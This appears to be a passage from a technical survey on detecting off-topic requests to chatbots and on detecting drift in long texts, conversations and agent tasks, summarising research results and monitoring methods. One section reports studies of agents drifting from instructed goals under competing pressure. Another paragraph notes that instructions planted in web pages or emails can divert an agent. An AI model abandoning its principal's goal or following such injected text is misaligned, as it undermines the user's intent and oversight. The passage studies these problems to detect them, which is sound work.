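Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues also tried giving each request the majority label among the examples within a fixed distance of it. If there are no examples within that distance, their software treats the request as off topic. This is a sensible default because no set of examples can cover every off-topic subject.

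Measuring similarity takes little computation but can miss many off-topic requests. In tests by Chua, Chan and Khoo, whose own method is described below, comparing the request with the system prompt caught only 42% of them, although 97% of the requests it flagged were off-topic. Its AUROC was 0.89, so a looser threshold would have caught more.

### Distance from in-scope activations

Ren and colleagues used the model's own hidden states instead of a separate embedding model. They averaged the hidden states of all the tokens in a text to get one list of numbers, x, and measured how far it was from typical in-scope text with the squared Mahalanobis distance:

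d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here μ is the average for in-scope texts, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. The superscript T turns the column of differences into a row, so the product is a single number.

Unlike ordinary distance, the formula allows for in-scope texts that form a long, thin cluster, an advantage *ReMaD* (2026) also points out. If the cluster has a standard deviation of 3 horizontally and 1 vertically, a text 3 units to the right of the centre has d² = 3²/3² = 1, while a text 3 units above the centre has d² = 3²/1² = 9. The second text is much more unusual, although both are the same ordinary distance from the centre.

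*Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (2021) had already applied this distance to users' messages. Ren and colleagues extended the idea to models that generate text, and added a relative version that subtracts the text's distance from general web text. A text that is unusual in every respect then scores lower than one that is unusual only for the intended subject. These are the AUROCs for separating BBC articles from other text:

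| Score | CNN and Daily Mail articles | Casual chat dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the summary | 0.424 | 0.851 |
| Distance of the input | 0.651 | 0.995 |
| Relative distance of the input | 0.828 | 0.999 |
| Distance of the summary | 0.944 | 0.985 |
| Relative distance of the summary | 0.958 | 0.998 |

Perplexity did worse than guessing at detecting the CNN and Daily Mail articles because the model tended to be more confident about them than about the BBC articles it was trained on. For translation, measuring the input usually, but not always, worked better than measuring the output, so developers should test both.

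For in-scope articles, the scope score had a correlation of only 0.05 with human ratings of summary quality, compared with 0.26 for perplexity. Across all the articles, combining the two scores raised the correlation from 0.30 for perplexity alone to 0.42.

The method performs poorly with few examples, which is the usual situation for a new chatbot, according to *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (Talur, Smirnov and Missault, 2026). It also assumes a single cluster, which *Rainproof* (2022) found to be wrong for text generators. If a bank's requests form one cluster about accounts and another about cards, the average falls between them, where there may be no in-scope requests. Measuring the distance to each cluster separately would avoid this.

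Averaging a text's token vectors can also hide differences between texts. A text with tokens at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) has the same average as one with tokens at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) replaces the plain average with a learned weighting of the tokens. With thresholds set to accept 95% of in-scope articles, the Mahalanobis method wrongly accepted an average of 39.7% of out-of-scope texts, compared with 4.7% for AP-OOD. The improvement was much smaller for translation, where AP-OOD accepted 70.4% and the best earlier method accepted 77.1%.

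### Classifiers trained on invented requests

A classifier needs labelled examples of off-topic requests, but a new system has no users to supply them. In an early solution, *CantTalkAboutThis* (2024) used a language model to write conversations that included off-topic distractors, then trained another model on those conversations to stay on topic.

*A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (Chua, Chan and Khoo, 2024) describes a general-purpose detector for off-topic requests, defined as those irrelevant to the scope in the system prompt. The researchers used GPT-4o to generate more than two million pairs of system prompts and requests, half on topic and half off topic. They varied the subject, length and style, and included very short and multilingual requests. They then trained small classifiers to predict whether the request in each pair was off topic. Because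 the system prompt is part of the input, the same classifier can work for a bank, a clinic or a library without retraining.

They built two versions. A bi-encoder processes the system prompt and the request separately and then combines the results, while a cross-encoder processes them together. These are the results on 17,201 pairs kept out of training:

| Method | Share of flags that were right | Share of off-topic requests caught |
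|---|---|---|
| Cross-encoder | 99% | 99% |
| Bi-encoder | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-4o mini as judge | 95% | 99% |
| GPT-4o told to refuse off-topic requests | 94% | 97% |
| Nearest of six labelled examples | 94% | 63% |
| Similarity to the system prompt | 97% | 42% |

GPT-4o wrote both the training and test pairs, which probably made the test easier. On pairs written by Llama 3.1 405B, the cross-encoder still caught 94% of the off-topic requests. Chua and colleagues warn that real requests may differ from invented ones. Both classifiers take about 0.03 seconds per request on an older GPU. Singapore's Government Technology Agency has used the off-topic detector internally since September 2024.

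A later study, *Fence* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026), suggests that the difference can be large. Lakara, Shi and Silavong built a detector for a JPMorgan chatbot that answers questions about cash management. One language model wrote off-topic requests, a second tried to tell them from real requests, and the software used the second model's explanations to make the next batch more realistic. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 250 of the generated requests and 250 real in-scope requests, then tested it on 200 real requests, 46 of them off topic.

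The trained model's accuracy was 76%, slightly below the 77% it would have got by never flagging anything. Accuracy is a poor measure here because most requests were on topic. Its macro F1, which gives equal weight to the on-topic and off-topic groups, was 0.66. These scores imply that it caught about 22 of the 46 off-topic requests and raised about 24 false alarms. GPT-5.2 had an accuracy of 72% and a macro F1 of 0.45, which imply that it caught only about two off-topic requests, possibly because its instructions described the scope badly.

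This was a small test of one chatbot, and the detector differs from Chua and colleagues' classifiers. Even so, a developer should test any detector on real requests before relying on it.

### Asking a language model to judge relevance

A language model can judge whether a request is relevant much as it judges claims against a document. The prompt contains the request and a description of the scope, so the model needs no training, and a developer can change the scope by editing the prompt. In Chua and colleagues' test, GPT-4o mini caught as many off-topic requests as the cross-encoder but raised more false alarms. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues consider such judges too slow and expensive to run on every request. A developer could run a small classifier first and send only the uncertain cases to a language model.

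### Learning from in-scope text alone

Some detectors are trained only on in-scope text. Emde and colleagues train a small guide model this way and reject an answer when the main model gives its tokens a much higher probability than the guide does. Suppose the main model gives each token in two answers a probability of 0.1. If the guide gives each token 0.05 in the first answer and 0.01 in the second, the ratios are 2 and 10. A limit of 5 would accept the first answer and reject the second.

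On medical questions, the best threshold rejected 99% of off-topic answers and 1% of in-scope ones. The off-topic answers came from a general reading test on other subjects, so they were probably easy to tell apart from medical ones. The guide also scores the answer without the question, so an answer such as "Once a year" could pass.

In *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, Shaheen and Mendelson (2026) track how a model's internal features change from one layer to the next. They use sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that convert each hidden state into a small number of active features out of about 16,000. Many features correspond to a recognizable concept, such as business acquisitions.

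For each in-scope text, the software averages the features over all the tokens, removes those that are common in all kinds of text, and keeps the ten strongest at each layer. It then counts how often feature i at one layer comes before feature j at the next, and estimates a probability:

p(j | i) = (C(i, j) + α) / (N(i) + αD)

C(i, j) is the number of times the pair (i, j) occurred, N(i) is the total count of pairs that start with i, and D is the number of features. The small constant α keeps unseen pairs from having a probability of zero. A new text's score is the average of −ln p over all its pairs. A pair with a probability of 40% adds 0.92 to the total before averaging, and one with a probability of 1% adds 4.61, so unfamiliar pairs raise the score.

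Shaheen and Mendelson tested the method on two Gemma 2 models. They compared it with a likelihood ratio, which measures how much fine-tuning on in-scope text changes the probability a model gives to a new text. These are the results for the 2-billion-parameter model:

| In-scope text / out-of-scope text | AUROC, layer transitions | AUROC, likelihood ratio | False alarms at 95% detection, layer transitions |
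|---|---|---|---|
| One news subject / three others | 0.88–0.98 | 0.73–0.82 | 3–51% |
| Five types of request / two others | 0.97 | 0.97 | 15% |
| Online newsgroups / film reviews | 0.92 | 0.998 | 62% |
| 150 types of request / anything else | 0.74 | 0.87 | 83% |

The method did best at separating news subjects and needs no fine-tuning of the language model. The likelihood ratio was better when the two kinds of text were very different. In the test with 150 narrow types of request, the features seem too coarse to show where the scope ends. The 9-billion-parameter model did better on that test, with an AUROC of 0.84, but worse on all four news subjects.

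The transitions seem to add information. A simpler version that only checked for familiar features or pairs of features had an average AUROC of 0.84 with single features and 0.92 with pairs from neighbouring layers. Like a probe, the method needs access to the model's hidden states, but also needs an SAE for each layer.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a system receives 10,000 requests, 2% of them off topic, and a detector catches 95% of those with a false alarm rate of 3%:

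| | Requests | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off topic | 200 | 190 | 10 |
| On topic | 9,800 | 294 | 9,506 |
| Total | 10,000 | 484 | 9,516 |

Only 190 of the 484 flags (39%) are correct. If half the requests were off topic, as in Chua and colleagues' test, 97% of the same detector's flags would be correct. For 90% of flags to be correct when 2% of requests are off topic, the developer would have to reduce false alarms to about 0.2% of on-topic requests.

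The cross-encoder's published 99% figures imply a false alarm rate of about 1%. By the same calculation, if 2% of requests were off topic, about 67% of its flags would be right, compared with about 28% for GPT-4o mini as judge.

### Choosing the threshold from the costs

The best threshold depends on how much harm each mistake does. If a request has probability p of being off topic, a miss costs M and a false alarm costs F, then flagging costs (1 − p)F on average and letting the request through costs pM. Flagging is therefore better when

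p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/5, or 20%. As with abstention, this works only if the probabilities are calibrated.

A classifier trained on equal numbers of on-topic and off-topic requests overestimates the probability that a request is off topic when such requests are rare. If 2% are off topic, the developer should multiply the odds by 0.02/0.98, or 1/49. A score of 0.5 then means a probability of 2%, and a score of 0.9 means about 16%. Chua and colleagues report that typical thresholds are between 0.4 and 0.6. At a 2% rate, a threshold of 0.5 on the uncorrected score makes sense only if a miss is about 49 times as bad as a false alarm.

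A developer can also compare total costs directly. In this example, a false alarm costs 1 and the detector handles the same 10,000 requests at three settings:

| Setting | Misses | False alarms | Total cost if a miss costs 1 | If it costs 20 | If it costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 200 | 0 | 200 | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| Catches 80%, 0.5% false alarms | 40 | 49 | 89 | 849 | 4,049 |
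| Catches 95%, 3% false alarms | 10 | 294 | 304 | 494 | 1,294 |
| Catches 99%, 10% false alarms | 2 | 980 | 982 | 1,020 | 1,180 |

As misses become more harmful, a setting that catches more becomes the best choice. If a miss is no worse than a false alarm, the 95% setting is worse than having no detector. A miss might be no worse than a false alarm if a bank's assistant occasionally explains how to boil an egg, but it probably is worse if the assistant gives medical advice.

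### Borderline requests and what to do with a flag

Many requests aren't clearly on or off subject. A bank customer who asks "What about Japan?" may be asking about card fees or holidays, and only the earlier messages can show which. A detector that checks each message alone will also miss a conversation that drifts off subject over many turns.

The labels in research datasets can be doubtful. Shaheen and Mendelson's detector, trained on business news, accepted a story about Intel's higher profits. This counted as an error because the dataset files the story under science and technology. Tone can also mislead people about whether a message is on topic. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues found that the documents behind a COVID-19 vaccine chatbot could answer some of the messages from hostile users.

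A more precise description of the scope can help. A bank, for example, could specify whether travel insurance, tax questions and small talk are in scope. In *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026), every model tested missed fewer out-of-scope actions when the permitted actions were stated explicitly. The researchers derived these descriptions from the correct answers, which made them complete, so a developer's own description might help less.

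The response to a flag should depend on how sure the detector is and how much a mistake would matter:

- Refusing suits requests that are clearly off topic. The message should say what the system can help with, so that a customer refused by mistake can rephrase.
- Redirecting suits requests that belong elsewhere, such as a tax question that the bank's assistant could answer with a link to the tax office.
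- Asking a question suits vague requests. It costs a genuine customer a few seconds, so the threshold for asking can be lower than the threshold for refusing.
- Passing the request to a person suits cases where either mistake would be serious. At one minute each, 484 flags would take about eight hours.

A second check can reduce that work. If a language model judge confirmed 95% of the correct flags and dismissed 90% of the false alarms, about 210 flags would remain, and 86% of them would be correct. The improvement would be smaller if the judge and the first detector tended to make the same mistakes. People who disguise off-topic requests can get past many of these checks, so error rates measured on ordinary requests don't apply to disguised ones.

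## Detecting drift in long texts, conversations and agent tasks

Language models often make more mistakes as a text gets longer, and they do a task much worse when the user explains it over several messages instead of one. Lowering the temperature does little to fix this, but putting everything into one message in a new conversation works much better. Slow drift is hard to see in any single turn, but a detector can catch it by adding up small departures from the task across turns.

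### How drift builds up

A model's output becomes part of its input, so one mistake makes related mistakes more likely. Suppose a model gets 5% of facts wrong when the previous fact was right, but 90% when the previous fact was wrong. If the first fact has a 5% chance of being wrong, the second has a chance of 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.90, or about 9%. The chance rises to about 19% by the fifth fact and 32% by the twentieth.

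Early instructions also make up a smaller share of the input as the text grows. A 200-token instruction is 20% of a 1,000-token conversation but 0.2% of a 100,000-token one. But *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) found that models rely too heavily on the first and last messages and neglect the ones in between. A model may therefore be more likely to neglect a requirement the user adds halfway through than the original request.

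### Right facts first, wrong facts later

Spataru, Hambro and colleagues (2024), in *Know When To Stop*, measured drift within a single text. They had Llama 2 70B write Wikipedia-style biographies of 500 people at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.9. Software split each biography into an average of 44 separate facts and checked them against Wikipedia. Only 45% of the facts were right.

To measure whether the wrong facts came late, they tried splitting each biography after every possible fact k and kept the highest value of

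½ × (share of the first k facts that are right + share of the remaining facts that are wrong)

Suppose a biography has ten facts. The first five are right, the next two are wrong, the eighth is right and the last two are wrong. The best split is after the fifth fact, where the score is ½ × (5/5 + 4/5) = 0.90. A score of 1 means that every right fact comes before every wrong one.

The average score was 0.78, but this is weaker evidence of drift than it looks, because choosing the best split raises the score even when the order is random. Suppose 20 of 44 facts are right, in random order, and the first is one of them. Splitting after that fact already gives ½ × (1 + 24/43), or 0.78. Spataru and colleagues report that leaving out splits near the ends changed the scores only slightly. As a fairer test, they also calculated how often a random shuffle of the same facts would score as high, and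 found significant drift in more than 40% of the biographies.

Drift usually began early. In 37% of the biographies, the best split fell within the first tenth of the facts, and fewer than 7% had ten correct facts before the first incorrect one. GPT-4 got more facts right (54%), but its drift score was also 0.78.

Some biographies became repetitive, and others gave the correct occupation but then described a made-up career. Plausible errors were the hardest to notice. A biography of the actor Matthew Perry began well but later described him as a member of a college fraternity, in words that match the Wikipedia page about his father.

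### Stopping early and resampling

If the wrong facts come late, a shorter text should be more accurate. Spataru and colleagues tried two ways to decide when to stop. The simpler one ends the text as soon as the end-of-text token is among the model's five or ten most likely tokens. The other generates three more biographies of the same person and measures how inconsistent each sentence is with them, much as SelfCheckGPT does. It ends the text when a sentence's inconsistency is, for example, 50% higher than the first sentence's.

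They also tried resampling, in which the model writes five versions of each sentence and the software keeps the one most consistent with the other biographies.

| Method | Facts per biography | Share that are right | Right facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early stop | 43.9 | 44.6% | 100% |
| Stop at the true drift point | 10.0 | 81.7% | 42% |
| Stop when the end token is in the top 5 | 14.5 | 58.0% | 43% |
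| Stop when the end token is in the top 10 | 5.4 | 70.3% | 19% |
| Stop when inconsistency rises by 50% | 13.4 | 67.6% | 46% |
| Resampling, no early stop | 40.2 | 53.3% | – |
| Resampling, stop when inconsistency rises by 50% | 17.1 | 67.2% | 54% |

The second row is a theoretical limit, because finding the true drift point requires knowing which facts are right. Stopping at a 50% rise in inconsistency removed about 20 of the 24 wrong facts in an average biography, and about 10 of the 20 right ones. Losing those right facts is worthwhile for medical advice but may not be for a first draft that someone will check. Resampling lost much less text but took roughly 40 times as much computation.

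The results were less clear on 5,000 Wikipedia topics of all kinds. Resampling improved every measure of accuracy, while stopping on the end token improved some and worsened others.

Chakrabarti found more recently that invented claims vary less when they follow another invented claim. This is a reason to compare a text with samples that start from scratch, as these methods do, because a fresh biography doesn't contain the earlier mistake unless the model makes it again.

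Spataru and colleagues also let the model ask questions of a second model that could search for answers. One question per biography did not change accuracy. Unlimited questions raised it to 54%, but the texts were less than half as long, and other methods did better at that length. The model asked questions when it was convenient instead of when it needed help, and it couldn't handle wrong answers. Current models are much better at using tools, so this result is probably weak evidence about them.

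### Getting lost in a conversation

People often explain what they want over several messages. Laban and colleagues simulated this by splitting 600 complete instructions into pieces and having GPT-4o mini play a user who reveals at most one piece per message. In one maths problem, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, needs 60, and loses 2 every 15 minutes to melting. The right answer is five hours. A model that answers before the user mentions melting will give three hours, and may then patch that answer instead of starting over.

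The researchers tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including code, database queries and summaries, in more than 200,000 conversations. When the instruction was split across several messages, scores were on average 39% lower than when the model got it all at once. Models that got all the pieces in one message scored 95% as well as with the original instruction, so the drop does not come from the splitting itself. Two messages were enough to lower scores in the two models tested for this. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did no better than the others, perhaps because their longer replies contained more assumptions.

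Most of the loss came from inconsistency. Each model attempted each instruction ten times, and the researchers compared its 90th-percentile and 10th-percentile scores, which measure its best and worst attempts. The 90th-percentile score fell only 16% in conversations, but the gap between the two scores more than doubled, to about 50 points. For a task that is either right or wrong, a gap that size means roughly half the instructions succeeded on some attempts and failed on others.

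Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, dispute this explanation and attribute the loss to models misunderstanding what the user wants, not to unreliability. A method based on that idea significantly reduced the loss across several models. The two explanations seem compatible, because a model that guesses the missing requirements will guess correctly on some attempts and misunderstand the user on others, which would look like unreliability in the scores.

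Tasks that split into independent parts are less prone to drift. Two models translated a document about as well when they received it two sentences per message as when they received it all at once, because a later sentence rarely changes how to translate an earlier one.

### Why temperature 0 doesn't fix conversations

Errors that come and go between attempts look like chance errors, which a low temperature should reduce. Laban and colleagues tested this on GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. The figures are gaps between the 90th- and 10th-percentile scores, so lower is better:

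| How the model gets the task | GPT-4o mini, T = 1 | T = 0 | GPT-4o, T = 1 | T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 16.0 | 6.8 | 17.8 | 2.8 |
| All pieces in one message | 20.2 | 9.5 | 20.2 | 5.8 |
| Several messages, simulated user at T = 1 | 49.8 | 51.0 | 41.0 | 31.8 |
| Several messages, simulated user at T = 0 | 38.5 | 30.5 | 35.8 | 29.7 |

Lowering the temperature worked well for single messages but had much less effect on conversations, and it had no effect on GPT-4o mini when the user's wording varied. The model's temperature doesn't control the user's phrasing, and a different phrasing may lead the model to rank a wrong answer above the right one.

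A gap of about 30 points remained even when both sides of the conversation used a temperature of 0. Rounding on the server can still change a word, which can change the user's next message and everything after it.

Both models are now old. The simulated user was also unusually cooperative, since it never changed its mind and always gave enough information by the end, so the researchers think real conversations go wrong more often. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, May 2026) reported that even frontier models still did worse over several turns.

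### Invented claims over several turns

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models invent more as a conversation continues. It has 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and coding. A second model asks two follow-up questions, and the model under test must cite a source for each factual claim. A judge model then finds and reads the sources, and counts a claim as a hallucination if the citation is wrong or the source doesn't support the claim, so a true claim with a bad citation also counts. For coding, the judge instead looks for packages and functions that don't exist, and a single one counts against the whole reply.

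These are the hallucination rates for the two models that did best with web search:

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| With web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning on | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| With web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |

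Search greatly reduced the hallucination rate on average, though the rate rose slightly for Claude on coding and for GPT-5.2 on law. Those two increases are small enough to be due to chance, because each coding figure is based on 600 replies and each legal figure on at most 1,500 claims.

Search helps a model find real sources more than it helps the model report them accurately. On research questions, it cut GPT-5.2's rate of wrong references from 28% to 6%, but 52% of the model's claims still lacked support in the source. This was partly because many papers are PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the search results. The judge that decided whether a source supported a claim agreed with two human annotators on 88% of decisions, and the annotators agreed with each other on 92.5%.

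In the subjects that required citations, hallucination rates rose in later turns. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a model's first reply appeared again later, which is consistent with models building on their own mistakes. In coding, the rate fell as conversations narrowed from broad requests, such as building a program, to fixing one function, which left less room for invention. Fan and colleagues also found that hallucination rates were "largely stable" across temperatures.

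### Agents with competing goals

An agent can work for hours without a user reading its output, so it has more time to drift from its instructions. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested what could make agents drift from a goal given in their instructions. In some tests, the environment contained a competing goal. In others, the agent first pursued a different goal as a means to its main one, which could become a habit. The researchers scored drift by how far the agent's behaviour departed from a neutral baseline.

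The baseline matters because agents make some mistakes even without pressure. Suppose an agent must buy from low-emission suppliers while colleagues keep messaging it to cut costs. If it picks a high-emission supplier in 4% of its orders without the messages and 25% with them, the messages account for 21 percentage points. Counting all 25% as drift would include errors the agent would have made anyway.

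All the agents drifted more when the task required them to adapt over a long period and when something actively pushed against the goal. More and less capable agents differed greatly in how well they kept to the goal. Follow-up tests suggested that as an agent's context grows, it increasingly copies patterns from earlier in that context. An agent that has spent 50 steps on a temporary goal may continue with it because its context is full of such steps.

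*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) uses the code from that study and argues that pressure from the context can undermine an agent's goals. It also cites Vending-Bench, a simulated vending machine business in which even capable models sometimes failed catastrophically over very long runs.

### Comparing each turn with the task

The simplest drift detector embeds each turn and the user's task, then measures the distance between them as 1 minus their cosine similarity. A scope check also uses embeddings and cosine similarity, but it compares each turn with everything the system may handle.

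The detector should compare each turn with the original task, not just with the previous turn. Suppose a history of the bicycle drifts towards rubber plantations, and each turn moves the text's embedding 15 degrees further in the same direction. Neighbouring turns have a cosine similarity of 0.97, so comparing them would not reveal the drift. After six turns, the text is 90 degrees from the task and their similarity is 0.

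Distance shows a change of subject but not a broken requirement. An agent told to book a hotel for under £100 might start comparing rooms at £180, and its text would still be very close to the task. A language model judge can catch this by checking the latest step against the goal. The judge's prompt should contain the goal, any changes the user has made to it and the latest output. Including the whole conversation could expose the judge to the misleading context that caused the drift. Each check takes a model call, so a developer might run the judge every ten steps and before any action that is hard to undo.

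### A running sum of small departures

A threshold on each turn catches sudden jumps but misses slow drift. The running sum that Duan and colleagues used to predict repetition loops can catch it, with each turn's distance from the task as the score:

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − r)

Here xᵢ is the distance of turn i and r is the reference level. Statisticians call this method CUSUM, short for cumulative sum.

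Suppose turns that stay on task have an average distance of 0.20, and the developer wants to catch drift that raises the average to 0.30. A common choice for r is the midpoint, 0.25. The developer sets the alarm at a sum of 0.40, and also flags any single turn with a distance above 0.50. Here are six turns:

| Turn | Distance | Distance − 0.25 | Running sum | Single-turn flag | Running-sum alarm |
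|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | −0.05 | 0 | No | No |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.07 | No | No |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.12 | No | No |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.22 | No | No |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.30 | No | No |
| 6 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.41 | No | Yes |

No turn comes close to 0.50, but five slightly high distances in a row are enough to raise the alarm. Lowering the single-turn threshold to 0.31 would catch this drift sooner but also flag every brief aside. With the running sum, a brief aside need not raise the alarm. If turn 2 had a distance of 0.45 and all the others 0.20, the sum would rise to 0.20 and fall back to 0 by turn 6.

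It helps to keep both checks because the single-turn check catches sudden jumps sooner than the sum does. A turn with a distance of 0.60 adds only 0.35 to the sum, which isn't enough for an alarm, but it immediately exceeds the single-turn threshold.

Long conversations give any detector more chances to be wrong. If each turn has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a 100-turn conversation has about a 63% chance of at least one. Developers should therefore set the detector's alarm threshold using whole conversations of realistic length.

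### When the user changes the subject

A new request from the user can produce a large distance without any drift. If someone reading about bicycles writes "Now tell me about rubber plantations", the software should replace the reference task and reset the running sum to 0. Otherwise, the detector would raise a false alarm when the model answers the new request.

Many messages add to a task without replacing it. In the snowball problem, the first message doesn't mention melting, so a detector that compares output only with that message might flag the most important detail as drift. A safer reference is a written list of the user's current requirements, updated after each message. If a requirement is unclear, the system can ask whether the user wants to change the task or add to it.

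Instructions in a web page or an email shouldn't change an agent's reference task unless the user has authorized the sender to change it. Otherwise, a message that diverts the agent from its goal would also change the reference task, and the detector would miss the drift.

### Restating, summarizing and starting again

Laban and colleagues tested two ways of reminding a model what the user had said. One added a final message that restated every piece of the instruction. The other repeated all the earlier pieces in every message. These are the average scores on four tasks:

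| How the model gets the task | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| The same, with a final restatement | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| The same, with every message repeating earlier pieces | 61.8 | 65.3 |

The final restatement recovered about half of the loss. Software can't easily apply it, because the last message can't be identified in advance. Repeating the pieces in every message is more practical, but it recovered only 31% of the loss for GPT-4o mini and 18% for GPT-4o.

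The second and fourth rows are the most useful comparison. In both, the model gets all the pieces in a single message, but in the fourth row the old conversation is still in its context, which lowers the score by 18 points for GPT-4o mini and 14 for GPT-4o. A reminder adds the right information but leaves the model's earlier wrong answers in context, while starting a new conversation with the same information removes them.

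Laban and colleagues therefore advise users to ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, then paste the result into a new conversation. Their test put the original pieces of the request into one message, so it did not show how well a summary works when the model writing it has already gone off track. Such a summary could list the model's own guesses as the user's requirements, so the user should check it before pasting it.

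Starting over is harder for an agent, because it may already have sent emails or changed files. Its new context needs the original goal word for word and an accurate record of what it has done. Copying the whole history would bring back the patterns that made the agent drift.

Developers can also train a model to handle instructions spread over several messages. Chen and colleagues use one model as both teacher and student. The teacher receives the whole task in one message, the student receives it over several, and training moves the student's behaviour towards the teacher's. On tasks spread this way, trained models with 3 to 14 billion parameters reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance, and they largely kept their ability to handle single messages.
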